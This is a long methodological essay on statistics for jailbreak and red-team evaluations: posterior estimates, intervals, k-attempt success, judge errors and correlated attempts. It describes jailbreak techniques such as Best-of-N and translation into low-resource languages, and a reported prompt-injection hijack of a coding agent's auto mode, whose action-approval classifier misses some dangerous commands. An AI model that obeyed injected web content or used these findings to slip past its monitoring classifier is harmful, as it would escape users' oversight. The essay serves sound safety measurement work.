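| B | 1 in 50 | 2% | 3.3% | 3.8% |
| C | 0 in 20 | 0% | 3.2% | 4.5% |
| D | 19 in 500 | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.0% |

Model A looks safer than B by the MAP but much less safe by the median or mean. Model C looks safer than D by the MAP and median but less safe by the mean. A leaderboard that ranks models by raw rate encourages developers to choose short tests, since a model that resists five attempts would tie for first with one that resists 5,000. Ranking by the mean or median penalizes short tests.

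A better way to compare two models is to calculate the probability that one has a higher rate than the other, as *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends. With uniform priors, the probability that A is easier to jailbreak than B is 80%, and the probability that C is easier to jailbreak than D is 43%. The evidence does not support a confident ranking of C and D, so it matters little that the mean and the median disagree. The order can also depend on the prior. Under the Jeffreys prior, C's mean falls to 2.4% while D's falls only to 3.9%, and C then looks safer by all three estimates.

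More attempts don't make a comparison between models fair if the models faced different attacks. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), one family of attacks against Fable 5 covered only 27 of 55 subcategories of harm. The researchers therefore compared all three target models only on the two attack families they had run at full scale against each. On those families, the success rates were 2.7% for Fable 5, 5.8% for Opus 4.8 and 8.2% for Fable 5.1. A posterior mean or median calculated from all the attempts would not have corrected for the missing attacks.

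### Intervals for small tests

An evaluator can avoid much of the dispute by publishing an interval. The usual formula relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), which implies that the average of many independent results is approximately normally distributed. For a raw rate r, it gives a 95% interval of

r ± 1.96 × √(r(1 − r)/n)

When no jailbreak succeeds, the observed rate r is zero and the interval has zero width. This would explain why a model card gives a margin of error for one success in 300 prompts but not for zero. For zero successes in 300 prompts, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1%.

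Two older methods avoid the problem. The Wilson interval contains every p for which the raw rate lies within 1.96 standard errors of p, where the standard error is calculated from p, not the raw rate. The Clopper-Pearson interval contains every p that an exact binomial test would not reject. A Bayesian can instead report a credible interval, such as the middle 95% of the posterior.

| Method | 0 in 20 | 1 in 20 |
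|---|---|---|
| CLT | 0% to 0% | −4.6% to 14.6% |
| Wilson | 0% to 16.1% | 0.9% to 23.6% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0% to 16.8% | 0.1% to 24.9% |
| Credible interval, uniform prior | 0.1% to 16.1% | 1.2% to 23.8% |

Some red-team researchers already publish Wilson intervals. *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (2026) reports a study of faithfulness in which language models attacked other models. When Llama-3.1-8B attacked Llama-3.1-70B, the success rate was 1.67%, with a Wilson interval from 1.13% to 2.45%. The interval extends further above the estimate than below it, as it should for a low rate.

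Bowyer and colleagues tested the methods on simulated benchmarks. They drew 100 true success rates from a uniform distribution, and for each rate they generated 200 data sets at each of four sizes: 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. They then counted how often each method's interval contained the true rate, and repeated the experiment five times. Even with 100 questions, the 95% CLT interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and it did so less often with fewer questions. Coverage for Wilson and credible intervals stayed close to the nominal level at every size. Clopper-Pearson intervals were wider than necessary, so their coverage was above the nominal level.

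The design somewhat favours the credible intervals. Bowyer and colleagues drew the true rates from the same uniform distribution they used as the prior, and a credible interval has exactly its nominal coverage on average when the prior matches the distribution of the true rates. When they simulated models that usually do well or badly but kept the uniform prior, the credible intervals still generally did at least as well as the CLT intervals.

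The uniform design also understates how poorly CLT intervals perform at low jailbreak rates. If a model's true rate is 5% and an evaluator makes 20 attempts, the CLT interval contains the true rate only 64% of the time, mostly because 36% of these tests have no successes and give an interval of zero width. Wilson and uniform-prior credible intervals contain it 92.5% of the time, and Clopper-Pearson intervals 98.4%. If the true rate is 2%, the CLT interval contains it only 33% of the time.

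Credible intervals can also miss a true rate close to zero. After 0 successes in 20 trials, the interval starts at 0.12% because it leaves out the lowest 2.5% of the posterior. It therefore misses a true rate of 0.1%, even though 0 successes is the best possible result. Kerman notes that coverage falls to zero in this region. After a test with no successes, an evaluator can avoid this by reporting a one-sided interval from 0% to 13.3%.

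For the evaluator with 20 failed attempts, the two-sided credible interval runs from 0.1% to 16.1%, which is about twelve times as wide as the gap between the posterior mean (4.5%) and median (3.2%). The data hardly distinguish the two, since 20 failures are only 1.3 times as probable at a rate of 3.2% as at 4.5%. Another 20 failures would lower the top of the interval to 8.6%.

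## From one attempt to many attempts and many prompts

An attacker whose first attempt fails can usually try again, so many readers want to know the chance that at least one of many attempts succeeds. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives both the share of attempts that succeeded and the share of test scenarios in which at least one attempt did. In most domains, single attempts rarely succeeded, but a persistent automated search could break most scenarios.

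If attempts are independent and p is fixed, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

k-attempt rate = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model with a per-attempt rate of 1% has a 100-attempt rate of 63%. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) use the same formula in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* and note that it does not cover attackers who adapt their prompts after each failure. Such attackers would probably succeed more often than the formula predicts.

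### 100 attempts after 20 failures

After 0 jailbreaks in 20 trials, the posterior for p under the uniform prior is Beta(1,21), with density 21 × (1 − p)^20. For a given p, the probability that 100 more attempts all fail is (1 − p)^100. Averaging this over the posterior gives 21/121, or 17.4%, so the posterior mean of the 100-attempt rate is 82.6%. After n trials with no jailbreaks, the posterior mean of the k-attempt rate is k/(n + 1 + k).

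Integrating over the posterior gives a 17% probability that all 100 attempts fail. Putting the mean per-attempt rate, 1/22, into the k-attempt formula instead gives a jailbreak probability of 1 − (21/22)^100, or 99.0%, which leaves only a 1% probability that all 100 fail.

The shortcut fails because the k-attempt rate levels off as p rises. At p = 5% the 100-attempt rate is already 99.4%, so higher values of p pull up the mean of p but barely raise the 100-attempt rate. Low values of p still reduce it substantially, and there is a 19% probability that p is below 1%, which would put the 100-attempt rate below 63%.

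| Attempts (k) | Mean of the k-attempt rate | Mean of p, converted | Median | MAP of the k-attempt rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5% | 4.5% | 3.2% | 0% |
| 10 | 32.3% | 37.2% | 28.1% | 0% |
| 21 | 50.0% | 62.4% | 50.0% | None (flat density) |
| 50 | 70.4% | 90.2% | 80.8% | 100% |
| 100 | 82.6% | 99.0% | 96.3% | 100% |

Suppose 100 different attacks have each failed 20 times, and their success rates are independent. An attacker who tries each of them once more has a 99.0% chance of at least one success. When every attempt repeats the same attack, that figure is wrong because all 100 attempts share one unknown rate, and if that rate is low, they will probably all fail.

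### How each estimate responds to a change of scale

After 20 failed jailbreak attempts, the MAP estimate of the per-attempt success rate is 0%, but the MAP estimate of the probability that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 100%.

1. After n failures, the probability that p is below x is 1 − (1 − x)^(n + 1).
2. The k-attempt rate is below y exactly when p is below 1 − (1 − y)^(1/k). Substituting this for x gives a probability of 1 − (1 − y)^((n + 1)/k).
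3. The density is the slope of that expression, ((n + 1)/k) × (1 − y)^((n + 1)/k − 1).

When k is smaller than n + 1, the last exponent is positive and the density is highest at y = 0. When k is larger than n + 1, the exponent is negative and the density grows without bound as y approaches 1. After 20 failed attempts, an evaluator who reports the MAP would therefore give a 0% chance of a jailbreak within 20 attempts and a 100% chance within 22.

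After one success in 20 trials, the MAP rises gradually with the number of attempts. The MAP of the 10-attempt rate is 61%, while converting the per-attempt MAP of 5% gives 40%. The MAP reaches 100% at 20 attempts.

The mode moves on the 100-attempt scale for the same reason as on a logarithmic scale. All per-attempt rates from 5% to 100% map to the top 0.6 percentage points. That range holds 34% of the posterior probability, so the density there is very high.

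The formula preserves the order of the possible rates, so converting the median per-attempt rate gives the median 100-attempt rate. Half the posterior probability lies below p = 3.2%, so half lies below a 100-attempt rate of 96.3%. The same is true of every other percentile. The middle 90% of the posterior runs from 22% to almost 100% on the 100-attempt scale, so the 100-attempt rate is still very uncertain after 20 attempts.

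The mean depends on the distances between possible rates, and the formula changes those distances. An evaluator who minimizes squared error on the 100-attempt scale reports 82.6%, which corresponds to a per-attempt rate of 1.7%. One who minimizes it on the per-attempt scale reports 4.5%. The mean is above the median for 10 attempts but below it for 50, so neither is always the more cautious estimate.

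The evaluator should decide which quantity readers need and work out its posterior before choosing an estimate. For an attacker who will make 100 further attempts, the mean of 82.6% is the probability of at least one success. Readers can convert the median of 96.3% to any other number of attempts, but it is not the probability of success.

The choice of prior still matters a great deal, as it does for a single attempt. Switching to the Jeffreys prior lowers the posterior mean of the 100-attempt rate from 82.6% to about 59%, and the posterior median from 96.3% to about 67%.

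### Averaging over prompts

Most evaluators test a set of prompts and publish an average. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that a single try per prompt misclassifies 7.6% of prompts, and recommends at least three.

Suppose an evaluator tries 100 prompts ten times each and every attempt fails. If each prompt has its own rate with an independent uniform prior, each posterior is Beta(1,11), with a mean of 8.3%, a median of 6.1% and a MAP of 0%. If the prompts all share a single rate, the evaluator can pool the 1,000 attempts, and the posterior mean is 1/1,002, or 0.1%.

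The two means differ by a factor of 83 because the priors add different amounts of imaginary data. Separate uniform priors for each prompt add 100 imaginary successes in 200 imaginary attempts, so the average is (0 + 100)/(1,000 + 200), or 8.3%. Pooling adds only one imaginary success and one imaginary failure in total.

Independent uniform priors on 100 prompts make a very strong claim about the average jailbreak rate. High and low rates tend to cancel out, so before any testing the average has a 95% probability of lying between 44% and 56%, and about a 1 in 10^58 probability of being below 10%. A thousand refusals in a row lower the estimated average a lot, but the new 95% credible interval still runs from 6.9% to 9.9%. The interval is narrow because the model assumes that errors in the 100 priors are unrelated, when all 100 are probably too high for the same reason.

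Means can be averaged because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, even when the quantities depend on one another. Medians do not add up this way, which is why Lewis objected to combining them across reactor accidents. The 100 medians average 6.1%, but the average rate has a posterior median of 8.3% and about a 0.1% posterior probability of being below 6.1%. Each prompt has a small chance of having a rate much higher than its median, and among 100 prompts, some almost certainly do.

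Averaging the MAPs gives 0%, but the most probable value of the average is 8.3%, so averaging the MAPs doesn't give the MAP of the average either. Vehtari notes that the median does not generalize easily to more than one dimension, so an evaluator can't simply take a single median of all 100 rates. The evaluator can instead draw a random rate for each prompt from that prompt's posterior, average the rates, repeat this many times, and take the median of the averages. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu and colleagues, 2025), an extended version of the study by Longjohn and colleagues, uses 10,000 such draws. For 100 prompts this takes less than a second and needs no further answers from the model.

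The same draws give the posterior for the lowest refusal rate on any prompt, which an average over prompts can hide. On the JailbreakBench prompts, Kher and colleagues found a 90% probability that gpt-4o-mini refuses at least one harmful prompt less than 2% of the time.

Independent uniform priors also distort this quantity when each prompt gets few attempts. If all ten attempts fail on each of 100 prompts, these priors give the highest per-attempt jailbreak rate among the prompts a posterior median of 36%.

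### Learning the prior from other prompts

A hierarchical model lets jailbreak rates differ between prompts, unlike pooling, while still using the other prompts' results to estimate each rate, which independent priors don't allow. It treats the rates as draws from a common distribution, often a Beta, and estimates its shape from all the prompts' results. Bowyer and colleagues say that a single figure for a model's k-attempt performance on a whole data set requires a hierarchical model. Kher and colleagues treated their prompts as independent for simplicity and list hierarchical modelling as future work.

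The simplest version is empirical Bayes, which uses the one prior that best fits the data. *DIAG* (2026), which applies the method to selecting mathematics questions for training, describes the prior by its mean, m0, and its weight, κ, measured in imaginary attempts. For a prompt with s successes in n attempts,

posterior mean = (s + κ × m0)/(n + κ)

*DIAG* sets m0 to the overall success rate. The estimate for a prompt is close to m0 when the prompt has few attempts and approaches the prompt's own raw rate as attempts increase.

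Suppose four of the 100 prompts each break in five of their ten attempts and the other 96 never break. The overall rate is then 2%. The table compares a uniform prior with learned priors of two different weights.

| Result for a prompt | Raw rate | Uniform prior | Learned mean, κ = 10 | Learned mean, κ = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 in 10 | 0% | 8.3% | 1% | 0.2% |
| 5 in 10 | 50% | 50% | 26% | 44% |
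| Average over 100 prompts | 2% | 10% | 2% | 2% |

Learning the mean from the data corrects the average estimate, but a weight of κ = 10 halves the estimates for the four weak prompts. This is a serious objection to choosing κ by hand, because those prompts are the ones a developer most needs to find. κ can also be learned from the data. The raw rates vary much more between prompts than chance alone would produce, and matching that variation gives a κ of about 1.3. If the 20 successes had fallen on 20 different prompts, the variation would be no larger than chance predicts, and the same method would estimate 2% for every prompt.

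The weight and mean together have a large effect on predictions for repeated attempts. The expected share of prompts that break within 100 attempts is about 10% with the learned prior and κ = 1.3, 90% with independent uniform priors, and 4% with raw rates.

When no prompt has broken, the overall rate is 0%, so empirical Bayes estimates 0% for every prompt. A full hierarchical model avoids this by giving the unknown mean, m0, a prior. Take 100 prompts with ten failed attempts each, a uniform prior on m0, and the weight kept at κ = 2, the same as for a uniform prior on each prompt. The average estimated rate for the tested prompts is then about 0.04%. For an untested prompt of the same kind, the estimate is higher, about 0.25%, because that prompt has not yet survived ten attempts.

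Both figures are far below the 8.3% from independent priors. The only change is that the prompts' priors now share an unknown mean, whereas before each had a mean fixed at 50%. The evaluator still has to choose a prior for m0, but 1,000 attempts now inform the estimate of m0.

Evaluations often have more than two levels, such as prompts within types of harm. The UK AI Security Institute has published a framework for such nested data. *HiBayES*, by Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, describes it as a way to measure uncertainty when tests of advanced systems are complex and expensive.

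### Predicting many attempts from few

When rates differ between prompts, the average per-attempt rate does not determine how many prompts will break. In *Depth, Not Breadth* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), one defence stopped 99.8% of individual attempts and another stopped 95.6%. Within 100 attempts per request, attackers broke 12 of 100 requests against the first defence and 10 against the second. If all requests had been equally vulnerable, the expected numbers would have been about 18 and 99. The second defence let through more attempts on average, but nearly all of these must have been for a few requests.

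A success rate over many attempts also doesn't determine the rate for a single attempt. If half the prompts produce a jailbreak within 100 attempts, every prompt might have a per-attempt rate of 0.7%, or half might succeed every time and the rest never. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) notes that its own experiment with 100 answers per request does not estimate the chance that a single answer is harmful.

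To predict the k-attempt rate for a set of prompts, an evaluator therefore needs the distribution of their rates. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, fit a Beta(α,β) distribution to the counts of successes for each request. They call their method SABER. The average k-attempt rate under the fitted distribution is

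1 − [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] × [Γ(β + k)/Γ(α + β + k)]

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. With α = 1 and β = 21, this gives the 82.6% from the earlier example.

For large k, the share of requests that remain unbroken after k attempts shrinks in proportion to k^(−α). The value of α describes how many requests have rates near zero, which are the ones left after the easy requests have broken. A smaller α means that more requests have rates near zero, so the unbroken share shrinks more slowly. The same effect explains why the priors give different results for a single prompt. After 20 failures, the probability that the next k attempts all fail shrinks roughly as 1/k under the uniform prior and 1/√k under the Jeffreys prior.

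The version of SABER that usually worked best starts from the observed result at n attempts:

predicted k-attempt rate = 1 − (1 − observed n-attempt rate) × (n/k)^α

If 60% of requests break within 100 attempts, the formula predicts 72% within 1,000 when α is 0.16, but 83% when α is 0.37.

Feng and colleagues tested SABER on 159 harmful requests, using twelve combinations of three attacks, two target models and two judges. For each request they made 10,000 attempts to establish the true rates, then used samples of 100 attempts to predict the share of requests that would produce a jailbreak within 1,000 attempts. SABER's mean absolute error was 1.66 percentage points, against 12.04 for a baseline that converted each request's raw rate. In one combination the true share was 75.2%, while SABER predicted 74.3% and the baseline predicted 63.4%.

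The baseline has the same problem as reporting the MAP. If a request has no successes in 100 attempts, the baseline predicts a rate of 0% for any number of attempts. But a request with a true per-attempt rate of 0.5% has a 61% chance of no successes in 100 attempts and a 99% chance of at least one in 1,000.

Replacing the MAP with a posterior mean would not be enough. For a request with 0 successes in 100 attempts, the uniform prior gives a mean 1,000-attempt success rate of 91%. The prior that Feng and colleagues fitted to the 75.2% combination, Beta(0.16,0.44), gives 32%. Both figures are posterior means, so the improvement comes from the prior.

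In another combination, the method used only ten attempts per request to predict the 50-attempt rate to within 0.25 points, while the baseline was off by almost 23. These results are encouraging, but they come from one set of requests and two models, GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, that are well behind the current frontier. Feng and colleagues also report that SABER's remaining errors are more often underestimates. They warn that α and β are specific to the requests, attack, target and judge, so an evaluator can't reuse them in a new test without checking.

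Hariri and colleagues prefer to rank models by posterior estimates of the per-attempt rate, because rankings by k-attempt success are often unstable when trials are few. The two rates rank models the same way on a single prompt, but the order can reverse across a set of prompts. Feng and colleagues found this kind of reversal between two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini, one of which succeeded on fewer requests than the other in one attempt but on more within 15. An evaluator worried about persistent attackers needs the k-attempt rate despite its instability, and should publish an interval with it.

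### Prompts that never break

Under any Beta distribution, every prompt has a rate above zero and will eventually break if the attacker keeps trying. Some prompts may be unbreakable under a given test, for example because a fixed filter always blocks them. Feng and colleagues suggest a zero-inflated model, in which a share π of prompts have a rate of zero and the rest follow a Beta distribution. The k-attempt rate then levels off at 1 − π instead of approaching 100%.

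For a single prompt, this is the half-and-half prior from Haldane's calculation. After 20 failures, it leaves a 1 in 22 chance that the attack can work at all. The mean 100-attempt rate is 82.6% of that, or 3.8%. Switching from a uniform prior to this one changes the result much more than choosing between the mean and the median under the uniform prior.

Whether evaluators need the extra term depends on the data. The ordinary Beta distribution passed a goodness-of-fit test in nine of Feng and colleagues' twelve combinations. Some of the other three had an unusually large share of requests with rates near 0 or near 1. *Estimating Pass@k from Fewer Samples with Hierarchical Bayesian Priors* (Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues, ICML 2026) tested hierarchical priors on coding tasks and found zero inflation particularly informative when many tasks had success rates close to zero. Jailbreak tests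 of a well-defended model would often produce similarly low rates.

A point mass at zero does not help model prompts that break almost every time. Feng and colleagues say a similar term could cover requests that always break. An evaluator should at least check that a fitted model reproduces the observed results before using it to predict thousands of further attempts.

Even a good fit can't show whether a prompt is unbreakable. A prompt with a per-attempt rate of 0.01% has a 99% chance of surviving 100 attempts, so it will usually look unbreakable, but it has a 63% chance of breaking within 10,000. Kazdan and colleagues simulate a benchmark in which half the tasks have a success rate of 30% and half are impossible. The k-attempt rate should level off at 50% as k grows. With too few attempts on the impossible tasks, their Beta model gives some of them a low but nonzero success rate and predicts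 too high a k-attempt rate.

Their remedy is to send each new attempt to the prompt with the fewest successes so far, breaking ties in favor of the one with the fewest attempts. Once several attempts on a prompt have succeeded, more attempts on it reveal little about the rates near zero. In a simulation with 64 tasks and 256 attempts, this cut the mean squared error of the predicted 1,000-attempt rate by about two thirds compared with equal allocation. The advantage largely disappears when most prompts are hard, because almost all of them then need more attempts.

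The best allocation also depends on what the evaluator wants to estimate. Kher and colleagues chose prompts to reduce uncertainty about how many prompts the model refuses more than 95% of the time. On JailbreakBench, this method had no significant advantage over equal allocation, because the model refuses nearly every prompt and it takes many answers to confirm that a prompt is above the threshold. With thresholds of 80% or lower, the method needed 54% to 84% fewer answers than equal allocation.

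If an evaluator can add prompts freely, testing more prompts is often more useful than making more attempts on each. For a total of 10,000 attempts and one typical Beta distribution, Feng and colleagues found that about ten attempts on each of 1,000 prompts gave the most precise estimate of α. When the set of prompts is fixed, they recommend testing all of them and using the remaining budget for more attempts on each.

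## Errors that no choice of estimate removes

Switching between the posterior mean, median and MAP doesn't correct problems with the test itself, because all three are computed from the same counts of attempts and successes. A judge can miscount the successes, and repeated attempts can carry less information than the same number of independent ones. The attacks in the test may also be weaker than those used against the model after release.

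### Judge errors

The calculations so far have assumed that every verdict is correct. Suppose instead that the judge flags a real jailbreak with probability t (the true positive rate) and flags a harmless response with probability f (the false positive rate). The evaluator then counts a success in two situations. Either the attempt succeeds and the judge notices, which has probability p × t, or it fails and the judge raises a false alarm, which has probability (1 − p) × f. Over a long test,

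observed rate = p × t + (1 − p) × f

If the true rate is 1% and a judge flags 90% of jailbreaks and 2% of harmless responses, the observed rate is 2.9%. Real jailbreaks contribute 0.9 percentage points of that and false alarms almost 2. More than two thirds of the responses the judge flags are therefore false alarms, even though it classifies about 98% of all responses correctly. If it flags 58 of 2,000 attempts, the uniform prior gives a posterior mean of 2.95% and a median of 2.93%, both nearly three times the true rate.

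An evaluator who knows t and f can solve the formula for p:

p = (observed rate − f) / (t − f)

This correction turns 2.9% back into 1%, but it works badly in small tests. With 20 attempts, the corrected rate is −2.3% if the judge flags nothing, 3.4% if it flags one response and 9.1% if it flags two. A model with a true rate of 1% would get the impossible negative rate in 56% of such tests. Reducing the standard error of the corrected rate to 0.25 percentage points would take about 5,800 attempts.

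Even that assumes f is known exactly. Suppose the evaluator estimates f from 200 responses that people labelled harmless, and the judge flagged four of them. The Wilson interval for f runs from 0.8% to 5.0%, so an observed rate of 2.9% is compatible with any true rate from zero to about 2.4%.

A Bayesian can avoid negative rates by using the observed-rate formula, instead of p, as the probability in the binomial model. The table shows the result for the same judge with a uniform prior on p.

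| Flagged responses | Estimate | Judge assumed perfect | Judge errors included |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 in 20 | Mean | 4.5% | 5.1% |
| 0 in 20 | Median | 3.2% | 3.6% |
| 1 in 20 | Mean | 9.1% | 8.7% |
| 1 in 20 | Median | 7.9% | 7.2% |
| 1 in 20 | MAP | 5% | 3.4% |

With so few attempts and such a good judge, the correction moves the mean by less than the distance between the mean and the median. Published judges are often much worse. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) used an ensemble of judges that passed 16.4% of hazardous responses as safe and flagged 37.9% of safe ones. If those error rates applied to every model, one that never gave a hazardous response would score 37.9%, and one with a true rate of 10% would score 42.5%. The benchmark deliberately accepts more false alarms in order to miss few hazardous responses, and it warns that absolute rates "should not be treated as precise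 point estimates". It instead grades each system against a fixed reference, which cancels the judge's errors only if the judge makes them equally often on both.

A judge can make different kinds of errors on two models even when it is equally accurate on both. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give an example of two models that both have a true jailbreak rate of 50%, scored by a judge that is 80% accurate on each. The expected measured rate is 60% for one model and 46% for the other, because the judge makes more false alarms on the first and misses more jailbreaks on the second. They also cite earlier work in which two judges often mistook a cautious habit of Claude 2.1 for compliance but rarely made that mistake with other models.

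### Audits of published success rates

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports the largest of several recent checks on judges. The researchers ran five attacks on four open-weight models, using 100 harmful requests, and collected human labels for 6,642 responses. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, four widely used judges did only slightly better than chance. One judge correctly classified 45% of the responses to unmodified requests from Llama-3.1-8B and 58% of those from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model.

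These figures need some care. To save money, the researchers labelled only responses that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged. That leaves out the plain refusals that almost any judge gets right, so a judge could be near chance on this set and still be accurate on most responses. The choice also means that the labels contain no information about jailbreaks StrongREJECT missed. But the flagged responses are the ones that make up a published success rate, and people considered only 1,437 of them harmful, or 22%. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless responses, but it also says that labels became rarer as harmfulness rose.)

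The researchers correct a success rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision, which is the share of flagged responses that really are harmful. In the example with a true rate of 1%, precision is 31% and the corrected figure is 0.9%, which is slightly too low because it leaves out the jailbreaks the judge missed. But precision depends on the model. The same judge has a precision of 92% on a model with a true rate of 20%. An evaluator who measured precision on that model and applied it to the model with a 1% rate would report 2.6%, which is close to the uncorrected rate.

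Repeated attempts make false alarms worse, because researchers usually count a request as broken if the judge flags any of the responses to it. With a false alarm rate of 2%, if all 100 attempts at a request fail, there is an 87% chance of at least one false alarm. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Best-of-N, which tries up to 10,000 random variations of a request, looked like the best attack but had the lowest success rate after correction. Using several judges does not reliably help, because on some requests nearly all of them gave the same wrong verdict.

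The choice of judge can also reverse a ranking. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* compares eight attacks on three small open-weight models, with 50 requests for each. One attack translates the request into a language with little training data, such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic. Its success rate over 150 cases was 96.0% according to keyword matching, which counts any response without a stock refusal phrase as a success, 62.7% according to a fine-tuned classifier, and 2.7% according to a language model following a detailed rubric. The attack ranked first under keyword matching and the classifier, but last under the rubric. The researchers read the 50 final responses from one model and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

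Neither automatic method was consistently stricter. An attack that wraps the request in a science-fiction story scored 0% with the classifier and 37.3% with the rubric. The study lacks human labels for each response, so it cannot give error rates for its judges. Some of the disagreement is about what counts as a jailbreak. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) counts a partly successful attack as a success. The labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* could mark instructions that would fail in practice as harmful, as long as the model was trying to comply.

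A judge that is a language model can also give different verdicts on the same response. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) tested four attacks, five models and two judges, and compared the usual rule, which requires one harmful verdict, with a stricter rule that requires ten in a row. The stricter rule lowered success rates by 12 to 24 percentage points. The effect disappeared when they set the judge's temperature, which controls how random its output is, to zero. Under the ten-verdict rule, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut the success rate of one attack from 86% to 32%.

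Monteuuis and colleagues conclude that published rates are inflated, but the ten-verdict rule has its own bias. A response that the judge calls harmful 95% of the time gets ten harmful verdicts in a row only 60% of the time. Some of their results also rest on only ten prompts, so one changed verdict moves the rate by ten percentage points. The recommendation to fix the judge's temperature and publish it is sound despite these problems.

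### Repeated attempts at one scenario

Dependence between attempts does not bias the raw rate, but it makes the posterior too narrow. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has an auto mode in which a classifier approves or blocks each action instead of the user. In July 2026, Trajectory Labs tested it for Anthropic with 72 prompt-injection scenarios, each run ten times. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5.

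With a uniform prior and 720 independent attempts, the posterior mean for one of these models is 1/722, or 0.14%. This is right if every scenario has the same success rate, so that a tenth run of one scenario is as informative as a first run of a new one. If each scenario instead always works or never does, nine of its ten runs add no information, so the number of attempts is effectively 72 and the posterior mean is 1/74, or 1.4%.

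Survey statisticians handle the cases in between with the design effect. Let m be the number of attempts per scenario and ρ the intraclass correlation, which is 0 when two attempts at the same scenario are no more alike than attempts at different ones, and 1 when they always have the same outcome. Then

effective number of attempts = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The table puts this number into the usual Beta formulas, which is an approximation, for 0 successes in 720 attempts.

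| ρ | Effective attempts | Mean | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 720 | 0.14% | 0.10% | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | 379 | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| 0.5 | 131 | 0.8% | 0.5% | 2.2% |
| 1 | 72 | 1.4% | 0.9% | 4.0% |

Every estimate is about ten times as large in the bottom row as in the top row, while the mean is only about 1.4 times the median in each row. The test cannot show which row is right, because 720 identical outcomes contain no information about ρ.

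Results from other benchmarks suggest that ρ varies widely. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) studied school mathematics problems generated from templates by changing names and numbers. A score based on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points when each problem came from its own template, and 9.2 points when ten templates supplied ten problems each. Ordinary 95% intervals, which treat the problems as independent, contained the true score 99% of the time in the first design and 51% in the second. ρ was about 0.74 for these problems, compared with 0.037 for software tasks grouped by project. A jailbreak test that rewords a few basic attacks many times looks more like the mathematics problems.

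Qiu also shows that earlier results can supply the missing information. On the software benchmark, he used the results of ten randomly chosen systems to predict how much the spread of another system's score would change if the tasks came from fewer projects. When the tasks came from at least two projects, the prediction was within 3% of the median for the other systems, but many individual systems differed from the prediction by more than that. In the mathematics example, widening the ordinary intervals by the square root of the design effect restored their coverage to between 93% and 98%.

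Something similar may be possible for auto mode. Trajectory Labs ran the same scenarios against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a comparable mode of OpenAI's coding agent, and 42 of 720 attempts (5.83%) succeeded. If those successes came from only five of the 72 scenarios, ρ is high and 72 is the better sample size, whereas 720 is closer if they came from 40 scenarios. A table of successes per scenario would let outside readers work this out, although ρ may differ between weaker and stronger systems.

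### Which attacks the test contains

On 26 August 2026, less than three weeks after Anthropic published its result, the security researcher wunderwuzzi described an attack on Claude Code with Opus 5 in auto mode. *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (wunderwuzzi, 2026) reports that the attack succeeded in 60% to 80% of a small sample of attempts. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* gives the counts for three versions of the attack as three of five, three of five and four of five. Anthropic responded that the behaviour is working as designed, according to *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page* (Constantin, 2026).

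Five attempts are enough to show that the two results measure different quantities. After 3 successes in 5, the 95% credible interval under a uniform prior runs from 22% to 88%. Under the more cautious posterior from Anthropic's test, which counts only 72 attempts, the probability that the rate exceeds 22% is about one in 75 million. Pooling the researcher's 15 attempts gives a mean of 64.7%, a median of 65.3% and a MAP of 66.7%, so the choice of estimate does not matter here either.

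Both results can be correct. The 72 scenarios were new to Anthropic, but the attacks in them were optimized against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. The researcher built his attack for the system he was testing and reported on one that worked. His figure is the success rate of a single strong attack, so readers can infer little from it about how often an average attack would succeed. Anthropic averaged over a particular collection of attacks, and that average is weak evidence about the strongest attack outside the collection.

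The jailbreak rate in real use depends on how common each attack becomes. If 2% of real attempts use an attack with a 65% success rate and the rest always fail, the overall rate is 1.3%, almost the same as the posterior mean for 72 attempts. If 20% of attempts use it, the rate is 13%. Publishing a successful attack could easily cause this increase, and no number of further runs of the original 72 scenarios would detect it.

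Anthropic's announcement contains other evidence that the result depends on the attacks. Even after Anthropic had strengthened the classifier, it missed 7% of the synthetic attacks that the safety organisation Apollo Research inserted into records of real coding sessions. In a study of 1,053 paid testers, the testers caught only 13.6% of the dangerous commands they were shown, and the classifier missed 11% of the same commands. These failure rates are for the classifier alone, so they are not directly comparable with the 0%, which also reflects the model's own resistance. That resistance probably accounts for most of the result, since the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09% without a classifier.

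*Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) makes a related argument about single attacks, which often have settings the tester can vary. A rate for one setting is not wrong, but readers also need to know how the rate varies across the others. By the same reasoning, the researcher would publish the counts for all three versions along with the pooled 10 of 15.

### When two rates are comparable

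Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The underlying quantities must be worth comparing (conceptual coherence), and each published rate must measure its quantity well (measurement validity). They ask evaluators to define the quantity by stating what counts as success, which distribution of harmful requests the test represents, what resources the attacker has, and how they combine attempts into one result per request.

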